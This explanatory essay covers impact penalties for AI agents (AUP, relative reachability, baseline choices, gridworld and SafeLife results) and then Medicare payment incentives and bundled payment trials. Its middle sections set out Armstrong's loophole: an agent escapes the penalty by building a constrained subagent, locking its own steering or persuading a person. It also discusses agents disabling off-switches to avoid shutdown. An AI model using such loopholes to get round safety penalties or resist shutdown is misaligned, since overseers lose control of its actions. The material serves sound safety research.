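$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

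In one of their gridworlds (small grids of squares on which a simulated agent moves), a crate blocks the way to the exit. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can instead take a slightly longer route, pushing the crate sideways so that it can be pushed back later. The table gives invented values for three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Crate by the wall | Crate in the middle | Agent at the door | Total change | Change divided by 15 |
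|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push crate sideways | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Push crate into corner | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 0.62 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 0.04 for the sideways push and 0.42 for the corner. If the exit is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces that value by 0.4 percent, a two-step detour reduces it by only 0.008, so the agent takes the detour.

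The formula also penalizes an agent for becoming better at reaching its auxiliary goals. This matters when people want to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, they will switch it off and it won't be able to achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain in ability. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from hiding from the people who want to correct it.

### Three baselines

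The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem with this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. That would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, even though this doesn't help with its own task.

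If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the customer eats in that world too, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of their gridworlds, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation while it remains intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent that had cured a patient could likewise lower its penalty by letting the patient die.

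The AUP formula above compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to break it. However, this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and compare this with what happens if it does nothing from now on.

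Rollouts don't always give an agent a reason to prevent delayed harm from its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the never-acted baseline, it would close the door. The paper recommends that baseline for this reason, even though it can also make an agent undo useful work.

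| Baseline | What it can reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Blocking changes that others make | Taking the customer's sushi |
| Never having acted | Undoing the benefits of the task | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Not acting at this step | Leaving a delayed effect to happen | Leaving the door open |

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Naiff and Goel point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so the stepwise baseline includes a crash. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent compare a plan for the next several steps with doing nothing for that whole period. The agent then has a reason to close the door it has just opened, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago, which people may now rely on.

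### Results in small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent should avoid trapping the crate, avoid bumping into a person, let people switch it off, leave a rescued vase alone, and let a pallet reach the person it is moving towards.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
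| AUP, stepwise with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. The version in the table fails two of the five tests because it uses the never-acted baseline and counts only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with their baseline and deviation.

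The off-switch shows why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is still running, discounted by 0.4 percent per step. Under this goal, disabling the switch is worth 250 and being shut down is worth 0. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which is worth 249. Without a rollout, the penalty therefore measures a change of 1 instead of 250.

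As few as five random auxiliary goals prevented side effects in the crate world, which supports the claim that trapping a crate interferes with many unrelated goals. The result is weaker evidence about real settings, because the designers built each world around one side effect and could check in advance what their penalty would do.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ran a less predictable test. They let an agent work on its task for ten steps, then gave it a new goal and scored it on both periods. Over 1,000 random new goals, the agent with the AUP penalty outscored an ordinary agent on 78 percent in the crate world but only 49 percent in the world with the person. Its average score was higher in both worlds, because it won by large margins on some goals in the world with the person. They don't know why the worlds differ, and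 they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

### Results in larger worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds with billions of possible states. Cells live or die according to their neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and every change to the green cells counts as a side effect. The AUP agent had a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed each view of the world into one number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

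| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

These results are encouraging for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In separate runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, and the results varied with the randomly generated worlds. The agents in the table were also tested in the eight worlds they had trained in.

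Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

The AUP penalty also makes episodes longer. With more green cells around, they averaged about 780 steps with the penalty and 472 without it. When $\lambda$ rose well above its usual value, the agent stopped moving, as a robot does when its energy penalty is too heavy. In the 2019 gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every other ability, so the agent received $1-\lambda$ for success, a negative reward.

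A designer could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does the task. Naiff and Goel object that this assumes some intermediate range is both safe and useful, and that people would notice if the agent left it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is of little use unless someone can recognize an undesirable outcome, and some side effects take years to appear.

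With a success floor, the designer doesn't need to set $\lambda$. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a vase in the agent's way with the eggs in an omelette. An agent that must make the omelette with the least impact walks around the vase but breaks the eggs, because every way of succeeding breaks them. But as with any other cost, the floor doesn't limit how high the impact can be.

### An agent that builds another and then does nothing

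Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent can escape such penalties by building a second agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he imagines a gridworld robot that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to have a robot reach a red button, so the penalty measures changes in its ability to achieve that. The robot can assemble another robot from three parts beside it.

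With the stepwise baseline, a robot that does nothing is compared with itself, so its penalty is

$$\big|Q_i(s,\varnothing)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|=0.$$

Once the second robot is running, the first can do nothing forever and incur no penalty, whatever the second one does, so the only penalties it has to incur are those for building the second robot.

Building another robot also carries no penalty in this example. Suppose the red button is five steps away, and reaching it after $n$ steps is worth $0.9^n$. A step towards it keeps the value at $0.9^5$, or 0.59. A step spent building or doing nothing delays the walk by one turn and lowers the value to $0.9^6$, or 0.53. The penalty is therefore 0.06 for walking towards the red button and zero for building another robot.

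Before switching the new robot on, the first robot programs it to stay still for two turns and then do whatever its builder wants. Because of this pause, switching it on doesn't affect the first robot's route to the red button when the penalty is calculated.

For the general case, Armstrong proposes a conditional program for the second agent. If the first agent starts pursuing auxiliary goal $i$, the second helps or hinders it just enough to keep $Q_i$ at its old value. If the first agent does anything else, the second can act freely. The calculation of $Q_i$ assumes that the first agent will pursue goal $i$, but in reality it does nothing, so the second agent never has to help or hinder it.

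This requires the second agent to recognize what the first is doing, and to help or hinder it by the right amount for every auxiliary goal. The first agent also has to make the program unchangeable before it finishes the construction, because a powerful machine that it could still reprogram would add to its own abilities. One commenter thought the arrangement was circular, because the second agent's behaviour depends on what is best for the first, which depends in turn on the second. Armstrong answered that a simple rule is enough, such as getting out of the way when the first agent moves.

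### How the baseline changes the argument

Rollouts limit the escape if they simulate the first agent doing nothing. Since the first agent really is doing nothing, the second agent can't tell the simulated case from the real one and has to behave acceptably in both. If the rollouts simulate some other policy, the second agent can tell the two cases apart and no longer has to behave acceptably in both.

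With the never-acted baseline, the first agent can't avoid the penalty just by standing still. Its abilities must stay close to what they would have been if it had never acted, and the result depends on which changes the penalty counts. Suppose it counts only gains in ability, and the short way to the blue button passes close to the red one. The first robot would be penalized for getting closer to the red button, so it would have to take a long detour. The second robot can go the short way, because the penalty depends only on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the first could get the red button pressed at once, and the penalty would count that as a gain in ability.

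The second robot isn't completely free, because actually pressing the red button would still bring a penalty. Armstrong concludes that a limit on what the agent could do becomes a weaker limit on what the two robots do.

A penalty on losses is less vulnerable to this loophole. If the first robot gives its only legs to the second robot and loses control of that robot, the first can no longer get the red button pressed and is penalized for that. Armstrong therefore thinks the argument undermines AUP, which was meant to stop agents from gaining power, much more than relative reachability. Naiff and Goel add that an agent that gains power can take drastic actions while keeping every state within reach, so the loophole weakens relative reachability indirectly.

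In Armstrong's example, nothing moves unless a robot moves it, so the starting-state and never-acted baselines are identical. They would give different results in a world that changes by itself.

### What building costs

Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that building a second agent probably uses up resources, and that the second agent would have to make up for this to keep the penalty at zero. But the first agent has reason to build it whenever the resulting penalty is lower than the penalty for doing the task directly. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 for each step the agent takes on its task, and 0.3 in total for building a second agent to do the task instead. The agent does a ten-step task itself, for a penalty of 0.2, but for a thirty-step task it builds the second agent, which reduces the penalty from 0.6 to 0.3. Penalizing construction therefore only discourages the agent from building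 a second one when the task is short. The penalty is lower because the designer doesn't count the second agent's work, as when an agent builds a successor to escape a penalty on its own thinking.

The designer could try to include the second agent's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong replies that nobody knows how to define a second agent. The second agent could be a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had wanted to go elsewhere.

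The agent may not need a second agent. If it can lock its own steering so that it can only go straight, it can walk past the red button without being able to turn towards it. Naiff and Goel note that it could also persuade a person to act for it. They think these problems affect the twenty billion questions less, because the questions describe the state of the world and don't depend on who changed it.

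### Replies to Armstrong

One commenter suggested deleting the baseline term from the penalty, but saw that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The penalty can't distinguish a person from a second agent. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and expected that a robust penalty would require detailed knowledge of the environment.

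Another commenter disagreed, apparently Turner, since he claims to have written the essay series *Reframing Impact*. He replied that simple measures already work in complex environments, that responsibility is a "red herring", and that the conceptual solution is quite simple. The SafeLife results support his claim about complex environments. But they don't address Armstrong's objection, because SafeLife tests whether an agent disturbs green cells, not whether it builds something to act for it.

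Armstrong showed that the formula permits the escape, but not that an agent trained with the penalty would find it. He worked out the programs by hand for a world with one auxiliary goal. With many goals, the second agent has to satisfy many conditions at once. He expects a capable agent to manage this, which seems plausible. The penalty would then work only on less capable agents, although designers need it most for capable ones.

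### Several criteria instead of one cost

A single penalty can miss things, such as the presence of a second agent. The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues instead use several performance and safety criteria to choose among the actions that keep their expected totals within the permitted region. The designer sets any trade-off between these totals by shaping the region, and the agent never combines the totals into one score.

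Dima and colleagues compare this with quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best few percent of a trusted set of actions. A quantilizer still ranks its actions by a single number, which they consider too restrictive for many uses.

Suppose three plans for a delivery all meet the success floor, and the designer applies three criteria.

| Plan | AUP penalty | Minutes of other people's time | Kilojoules |
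|---|---|---|---|
| Build a second robot | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Push through a crowd | 0.02 | 10 | 9 |
| Take the usual corridor | 0.10 | 3 | 5 |

An agent that minimizes the AUP penalty builds the second robot. With limits of 0.15, 5 minutes and 10 kilojoules, only the usual corridor is acceptable. But the designer has to choose the limits, and they don't catch harms that none of the criteria measures. An agent that minimizes a weighted sum of the criteria is again minimizing a single cost.

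A designer can also combine objectives by ranking them in a strict order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents (2025)* ranks five terms, with an AUP penalty fourth and the task itself last. In its model, the agent waits for the human, sends only truthful messages, and then picks the message with the least impact. The task matters only when messages tie on all four higher terms. A success-constrained agent instead puts reaching its goal ahead of reducing its impact.

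An aspiration about the expected total also does not fix the total in each run. An agent that aims for an average of ten paperclips can make twenty half the time and none otherwise. A criterion that favours predictable results would rule this out, but the designer would have to define and measure one more quantity.

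## Hospitals paid a fixed price per patient

Until October 1983, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, repaid hospitals for what they spent on its patients. It then switched to prospective payment, under which it pays the hospital a fixed price for each patient, however long the patient stays. A hospital that spends less than the price keeps the difference.

### What the fixed price rewards

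Medicare sorts patients into diagnosis related groups, such as people with a hip fracture. According to HHS, the US health department, the price for each group depends on the average cost of treating a patient in it. Suppose the price for a hip operation is \$6,000 and each day in hospital costs the hospital \$600. Under the old rule, the hospital received \$6,000 for a ten-day stay and \$4,200 for a seven-day stay, so it gained nothing from the shorter one. Under the new rule, it receives \$6,000 either way and keeps \$1,800 if the patient leaves after seven days.

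If $P$ is the price and $C$ is the cost of the stay, the hospital keeps $P-C$. It can't change $P$, so it keeps the most by minimizing $C$. This is close to minimizing cost subject to finishing a task, where the task is a completed stay. But the payment rule sets no minimum for how well the patient must be when the stay ends, so that minimum has to come from doctors' standards, outside reviewers and the fear of lawsuits.

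Hospitals also have some choice over which tasks they take on. HHS points out that the fixed price encourages them to avoid patients who cost more than the average for their group. And when a patient has to come back, the hospital normally receives a second fixed price, so a stay that fails can bring in more money than one that succeeds. (Medicare pays extra for exceptionally expensive cases, which softens the incentive to avoid them.)

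### The RAND comparison

The whole country changed at about the same time, so researchers had no control group. A team from the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles compared patients from before and after the change. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the project. The team collected the records of 16,758 patients at 300 hospitals in five states. Half of the patients were in hospital in 1981–82 and half in 1985–86.

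Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation*, report the outcomes for 14,012 patients with heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke. (The other 2,746 are apparently the patients with depression whom Wells, Rogers and colleagues (1993), in *Quality of Care for Hospitalized Depressed Elderly Patients*, studied separately.)

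The average stay fell by 24 percent. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 percent, but this figure exaggerates the improvement. If a patient leaves after seven days instead of ten and dies on the ninth, the death no longer happens in hospital. Counting deaths over a fixed period from admission avoids this problem. After adjusting for how sick patients were when they arrived, Kahn and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days fell by 1.1 percentage points. Deaths within 180 days hardly changed, going from 29.6 to 29.0 percent.

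More patients left hospital in an unstable condition, with an acute problem such as a fever or breathlessness that had not settled. According to Draper and colleagues, their share rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, from about one patient in seven to one in six. The number who went home unstable, rather than to another institution, rose by 43 percent. Of the patients who were unstable when they left, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of those who were stable.

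Draper and colleagues argue that these discharges did not outweigh other improvements in care, because overall mortality fell. That is true, but it doesn't show that the discharges were harmless. Suppose instability caused the whole gap between 16 and 10 percent. Three more unstable patients in every hundred would then mean

$$0.03\times0.06=0.0018,$$

or about two more deaths per 1,000 patients. This is probably too high, since unstable patients are often sicker to begin with. Even so, the 30-day death rate fell by 11 per 1,000, and hospital care had been improving since before 1983. A harm of two per 1,000 could easily go unnoticed within an improvement of that size.

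In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation* (1990), Rogers, Draper and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prospective payment from this longer trend by studying changes over time and comparing groups of patients and hospitals. They concluded that prospective payment had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to be medically unstable when they went home.

*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* compared hospitals whose average price rose under the new rule with hospitals whose average price fell. The rule removed the payment for each extra treatment at all of them. Where the price fell, a greater share of deaths came in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference in mortality had disappeared one or two years after discharge. Lower prices therefore seem to have brought some deaths forward, which a count of deaths after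 two years would not show.

Draper and colleagues found no change in readmissions for any of the diseases they studied, while the study of price changes found a rising trend and attributed it to the loss of payment for extra treatment.

### Savings that someone else paid for

A shorter stay saves the hospital money whether or not the patient still needs care. *Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System* (Neu and Harrison, 1988) explains that hospitals could shorten some stays by discharging patients to nursing facilities or home health care. Medicare paid for much of this care separately, so it could pay the full price of a hospital stay and then pay another provider for recovery that used to happen in the hospital.

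In the hip example, the hospital saves \$1,800 by discharging the patient three days early. The costs to others in this table are also invented.

| What happens after the early discharge | Hospital saves | Others pay or lose | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient no longer needs care | \$1,800 | \$0 | \$1,800 |
| The patient spends ten days in a nursing facility | \$1,800 | \$1,500 | \$300 |
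| A daughter misses three weeks of work to provide care | \$1,800 | \$2,100 | −\$300 |

The hospital's accounts look the same in all three cases. The first is a real saving. The second is mostly cost shifting, although moving the patient to a cheaper bed saves something. In the third, the hospital saves less than the daughter loses.

Among patients who had lived at home before admission, Kahn and colleagues found that the share who did not go straight back home rose by 4 percentage points. Another 1 percent had a prolonged stay in a nursing home. These increases are modest next to the 24 percent cut in the average stay, so many patients with shorter stays must still have gone home. Some no longer needed a hospital bed, while others finished recovering with help from relatives, whose time appears in neither the hospital's accounts nor Medicare's. The RAND evidence can't show how common each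 case was.

In *Medicare's prospective payment system*, Coulam and Gaumer (1992) reviewed the research and concluded that the change had achieved most of its intended effects on costs. They also saw some hope that the worst fears about quality had not come true, but thought the research left basic questions about effectiveness and fairness unanswered.

### A charge for harm, or a bargain

Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the government can correct an externality by charging decision-makers for the harm they cause others. Suppose that discharging a patient one day early saves the hospital \$600 but costs the family \$900 in missed work and added risk. If the hospital had to pay that \$900, it would keep the patient another day.

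The charge for an early discharge should depend on how much harm it does. Suppose a visit from a nurse costs \$150 and reduces the family's loss to \$200. An early discharge with the visit then costs \$350, which is less than the \$600 for another day in hospital. A hospital that pays for the actual harm would arrange the visit, while one that pays a flat \$900 for each early discharge would keep the patient in bed. But charging for the actual harm requires someone to measure it, and there are no invoices for the family's time.

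Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), objected that charging the party who causes the harm may not lead to the cheapest remedy, because the other party may be better placed to avoid the harm. If the hospital owes nothing, the family can hire the nurse and lose \$350 instead of \$900. The nurse therefore comes whether or not the hospital is liable, and liability only determines who pays. If no nurse is available, the family could offer the hospital \$700 for the extra day, and both would gain.

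Coase stressed that bargains like this have costs, which can prevent them. A family may have only a few hours' notice of a discharge, may not know the risk, and may not have \$700. The hospital discharges thousands of patients and can learn which ones tend to develop problems. These are good reasons to make the hospital responsible for medical problems after discharge. But the family can deal with a loose rug on the stairs far more cheaply than the hospital can.

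### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks require the same time and attention, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better with a weaker reward.

Suppose a team of hospital staff has six hours a day. Each hour spent speeding up discharges saves the hospital \$300, which appears in its accounts. The team can also spend up to three hours preparing patients for home, for instance by teaching them how to take their medicines. The first of these hours prevents \$800 of harm, the second \$500 and the third \$200, but nobody records any of it.

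The staff care about their patients, but not enough to ignore a large bonus. Suppose they value preventing harm at a tenth of what it is worth, so that the three hours of preparation are worth \$80, \$50 and \$20 to them. They move an hour from preparation to speeding up discharges if the bonus for doing so is larger than that hour's value to them.

| Bonus per hour | Hours speeding up discharges | Hours preparing patients | Recorded saving | Harm prevented | Total benefit |
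|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 3 | 3 | \$900 | \$1,500 | \$2,400 |
| \$30 | 4 | 2 | \$1,200 | \$1,300 | \$2,500 |
| \$60 | 5 | 1 | \$1,500 | \$800 | \$2,300 |
| \$100 | 6 | 0 | \$1,800 | \$0 | \$1,800 |

The recorded saving doubles from the first row to the last, while the total benefit falls by a quarter. A manager who saw only the accounts would choose the largest bonus. Of the four bonuses, \$30 gives the highest total benefit, because it shifts only the one hour of preparation that was worth less than an hour of faster discharges. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes, a strong enough reward reduces the unmeasured work to its minimum, but here the staff's concern for patients keeps it above that minimum until the bonus gets large.

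If the third hour of preparation prevented \$400 of harm instead of \$200, the best bonus would be zero, because any hour a bonus drew away from preparation would have been worth more there. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best in such cases. Weaker incentives make sense if the unmeasured work matters, if it competes with the measured work, and if people would do a fair amount of it without a reward. If the staff never prepared patients, even a large bonus wouldn't displace any preparation.

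A hospital paid a fixed price keeps everything it saves, which gives it a very strong incentive to cut costs. Medicare could weaken this incentive by paying half of the fixed price plus half of the actual cost. In the hip example, a hospital that cut its costs from \$6,000 to \$4,200 would then receive \$5,100 and keep \$900 instead of \$1,800. It would have less reason to discharge patients early, but also to eliminate real waste.

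Holmström and Milgrom also considered changing who does what. If one nurse only prepares patients to go home and someone else manages the beds, a bonus for free beds no longer tempts the nurse to skip the preparation. Employers can also measure the neglected task, although people may be able to manipulate the new measure, as happened with ambulance queues under the four-hour target.

### Bundled payment for joint replacements

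Medicare has tried to make hospitals responsible for more of the cost of treatment through bundled payment, which covers both an operation and the care that follows. In April 2016 it randomly assigned 75 markets to bundled payment for knee and hip replacements and 121 to business as usual, according to The Incidental Economist's *Can Paying for a Health Problem as a Whole*. Hospitals in the bundled-payment markets had to take part. If the programme had been voluntary, the hospitals that joined might already have been more efficient than the rest, or found it easier to become so, and it would be hard to tell how much of their savings came from the payment rule. The random assignment also makes this much stronger evidence than the RAND team's comparison of different years.

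*Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement* (Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues, 2018) analysed the program's first year. A hospital earned a bonus if Medicare's spending per case was below a target price and the hospital met quality standards. The standards work like a success floor, at least for the aspects of quality they measure.

Significantly fewer patients in the bundled-payment markets went from hospital to an institution such as a nursing facility. Total Medicare spending per case was not significantly different, according to the summary in the AEA RCT Registry, which lists economists' randomized trials. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform Program* does describe a fall in spending per case, but no net saving for Medicare once the bonuses are included. It also reports no evidence of an effect on the quality of care,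 the number of patients treated or the mix of patients. The last result is some evidence that hospitals did not turn away expensive patients, at least in the first year.

The reduction in nursing-facility care may be a real saving, because many patients recover well at home from a joint replacement. But the cost may instead have shifted to families. In the earlier table, a hospital under the fixed price alone saves \$1,800 whether the patient goes to a nursing facility or is cared for by a daughter. If the hospital is also responsible for the \$1,500 nursing bill, it saves only \$300 with the facility but still \$1,800 with the daughter. The wider boundary removes the incentive to shift costs to nursing facilities but creates a new one to shift them to families. In this example, it favours the option with the highest total cost.

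Evidence from outside the trial fits this concern. *Trends in Receipt of Help at Home After Hospital Discharge* reports that the share of older adults who received help at home after leaving hospital rose between 2011 and 2017, while Medicare-funded institutional care declined. It suggests that unpaid carers probably provided much of the extra help. Bundled payment for joint replacements can't have caused most of the rise, because it began only in 2016, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell how much other payment rules contributed. To test the concern directly, researchers would have to record relatives' hours in both groups of markets.

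In 2018 the Trump administration kept participation mandatory for most hospitals in only 34 of the 67 areas, those with the highest payments, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Participation became voluntary in the other 33, which brought back the problem of hospitals choosing whether to join.

### Readmission penalties and deaths

Hospitals receive a second payment when a patient comes back, so Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program lowers payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days. This gives hospitals a reason to prepare patients better for going home, but also a reason not to readmit patients who need it, and a patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission.

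Readmissions fell, and some researchers worried that deaths had risen as a result. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* examined this with data on all patients in traditional Medicare who had a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Deaths in hospital declined for all three conditions. Deaths within 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure from 2007 and for pneumonia from 2006, but both increases began more than three years before the government announced the programme. Neither increase sped up after the announcement or after the penalties began.

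Much of the dispute is about how to treat a trend that was already under way. If a death rate rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points a year, its average over the three years after any date is 0.3 points higher than over the three years before it. Someone who compares only those averages could blame the penalties for the whole increase, even if they had no effect. Checking whether the death rate's slope changed when the penalties began avoids this mistake.

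That approach has a weakness too, because it assumes the earlier trend would have continued. If deaths would have levelled off without the penalties, a steady rise could include deaths the penalties caused. The study is good evidence against a sudden increase in deaths, but it can't rule out a gradual effect like this.

*Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* is more critical of Medicare's financial incentives for quality. It found no consistent improvement in quality or safety, and the hospital death rates it examined were generally getting worse. The programmes didn't necessarily cause the worsening, but the lack of consistent improvement counts against incentives meant to improve care. The paper recommends redesigning the programmes before expanding them.

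### The mandatory programme that began in 2026

In January 2026 Medicare started a larger mandatory bundle called TEAM, described in *Transforming Episode Accountability Model* by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The programme lasts five years, and hospitals in selected regions have to take part. It covers heart bypass surgery, major bowel operations, joint replacements in the leg, surgery for hip and thigh fractures, and spinal fusion. Each hospital is responsible for the patient's care from admission, or from an outpatient procedure, until 30 days after the patient leaves, according to a separate CMS summary.

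LeadingAge's *CMS List 743 Hospitals Required to Participate in TEAM* adds that the bundle includes care from nursing facilities, home health agencies and hospices. HFMA's *Hospitals can use 2026 to prepare for CMS TEAM bundled payment risk* (March 2026) puts the number of hospitals at nearly 750, in 188 markets.

CMS phases in the financial risk through separate tracks. HFMA describes 2026 as a rehearsal in which hospitals can earn money but not lose it. From 2027, up to 20 percent of a hospital's target payment can be at stake. The first year is still under way, so it is too early to tell whether losses change behaviour more than bonuses did in the first year of the joint-replacement trial.

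Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Updates to TEAM Model* reports that, before the programme started, CMS also removed from it hospitals' health equity plans and the screening and reporting of patients' social needs. Such screening typically covers housing, food and transport, which can affect how well someone copes after an operation.

The length of the episode also affects which problems a hospital has reason to prevent. The earlier joint-replacement programme counted costs for 90 days after discharge, so treatment for an infection on day 40 raised the hospital's measured cost. TEAM's shorter episode excludes that treatment, which gives hospitals less reason to prevent problems that appear late. Neither programme includes the time relatives spend on care in the hospital's measured cost.
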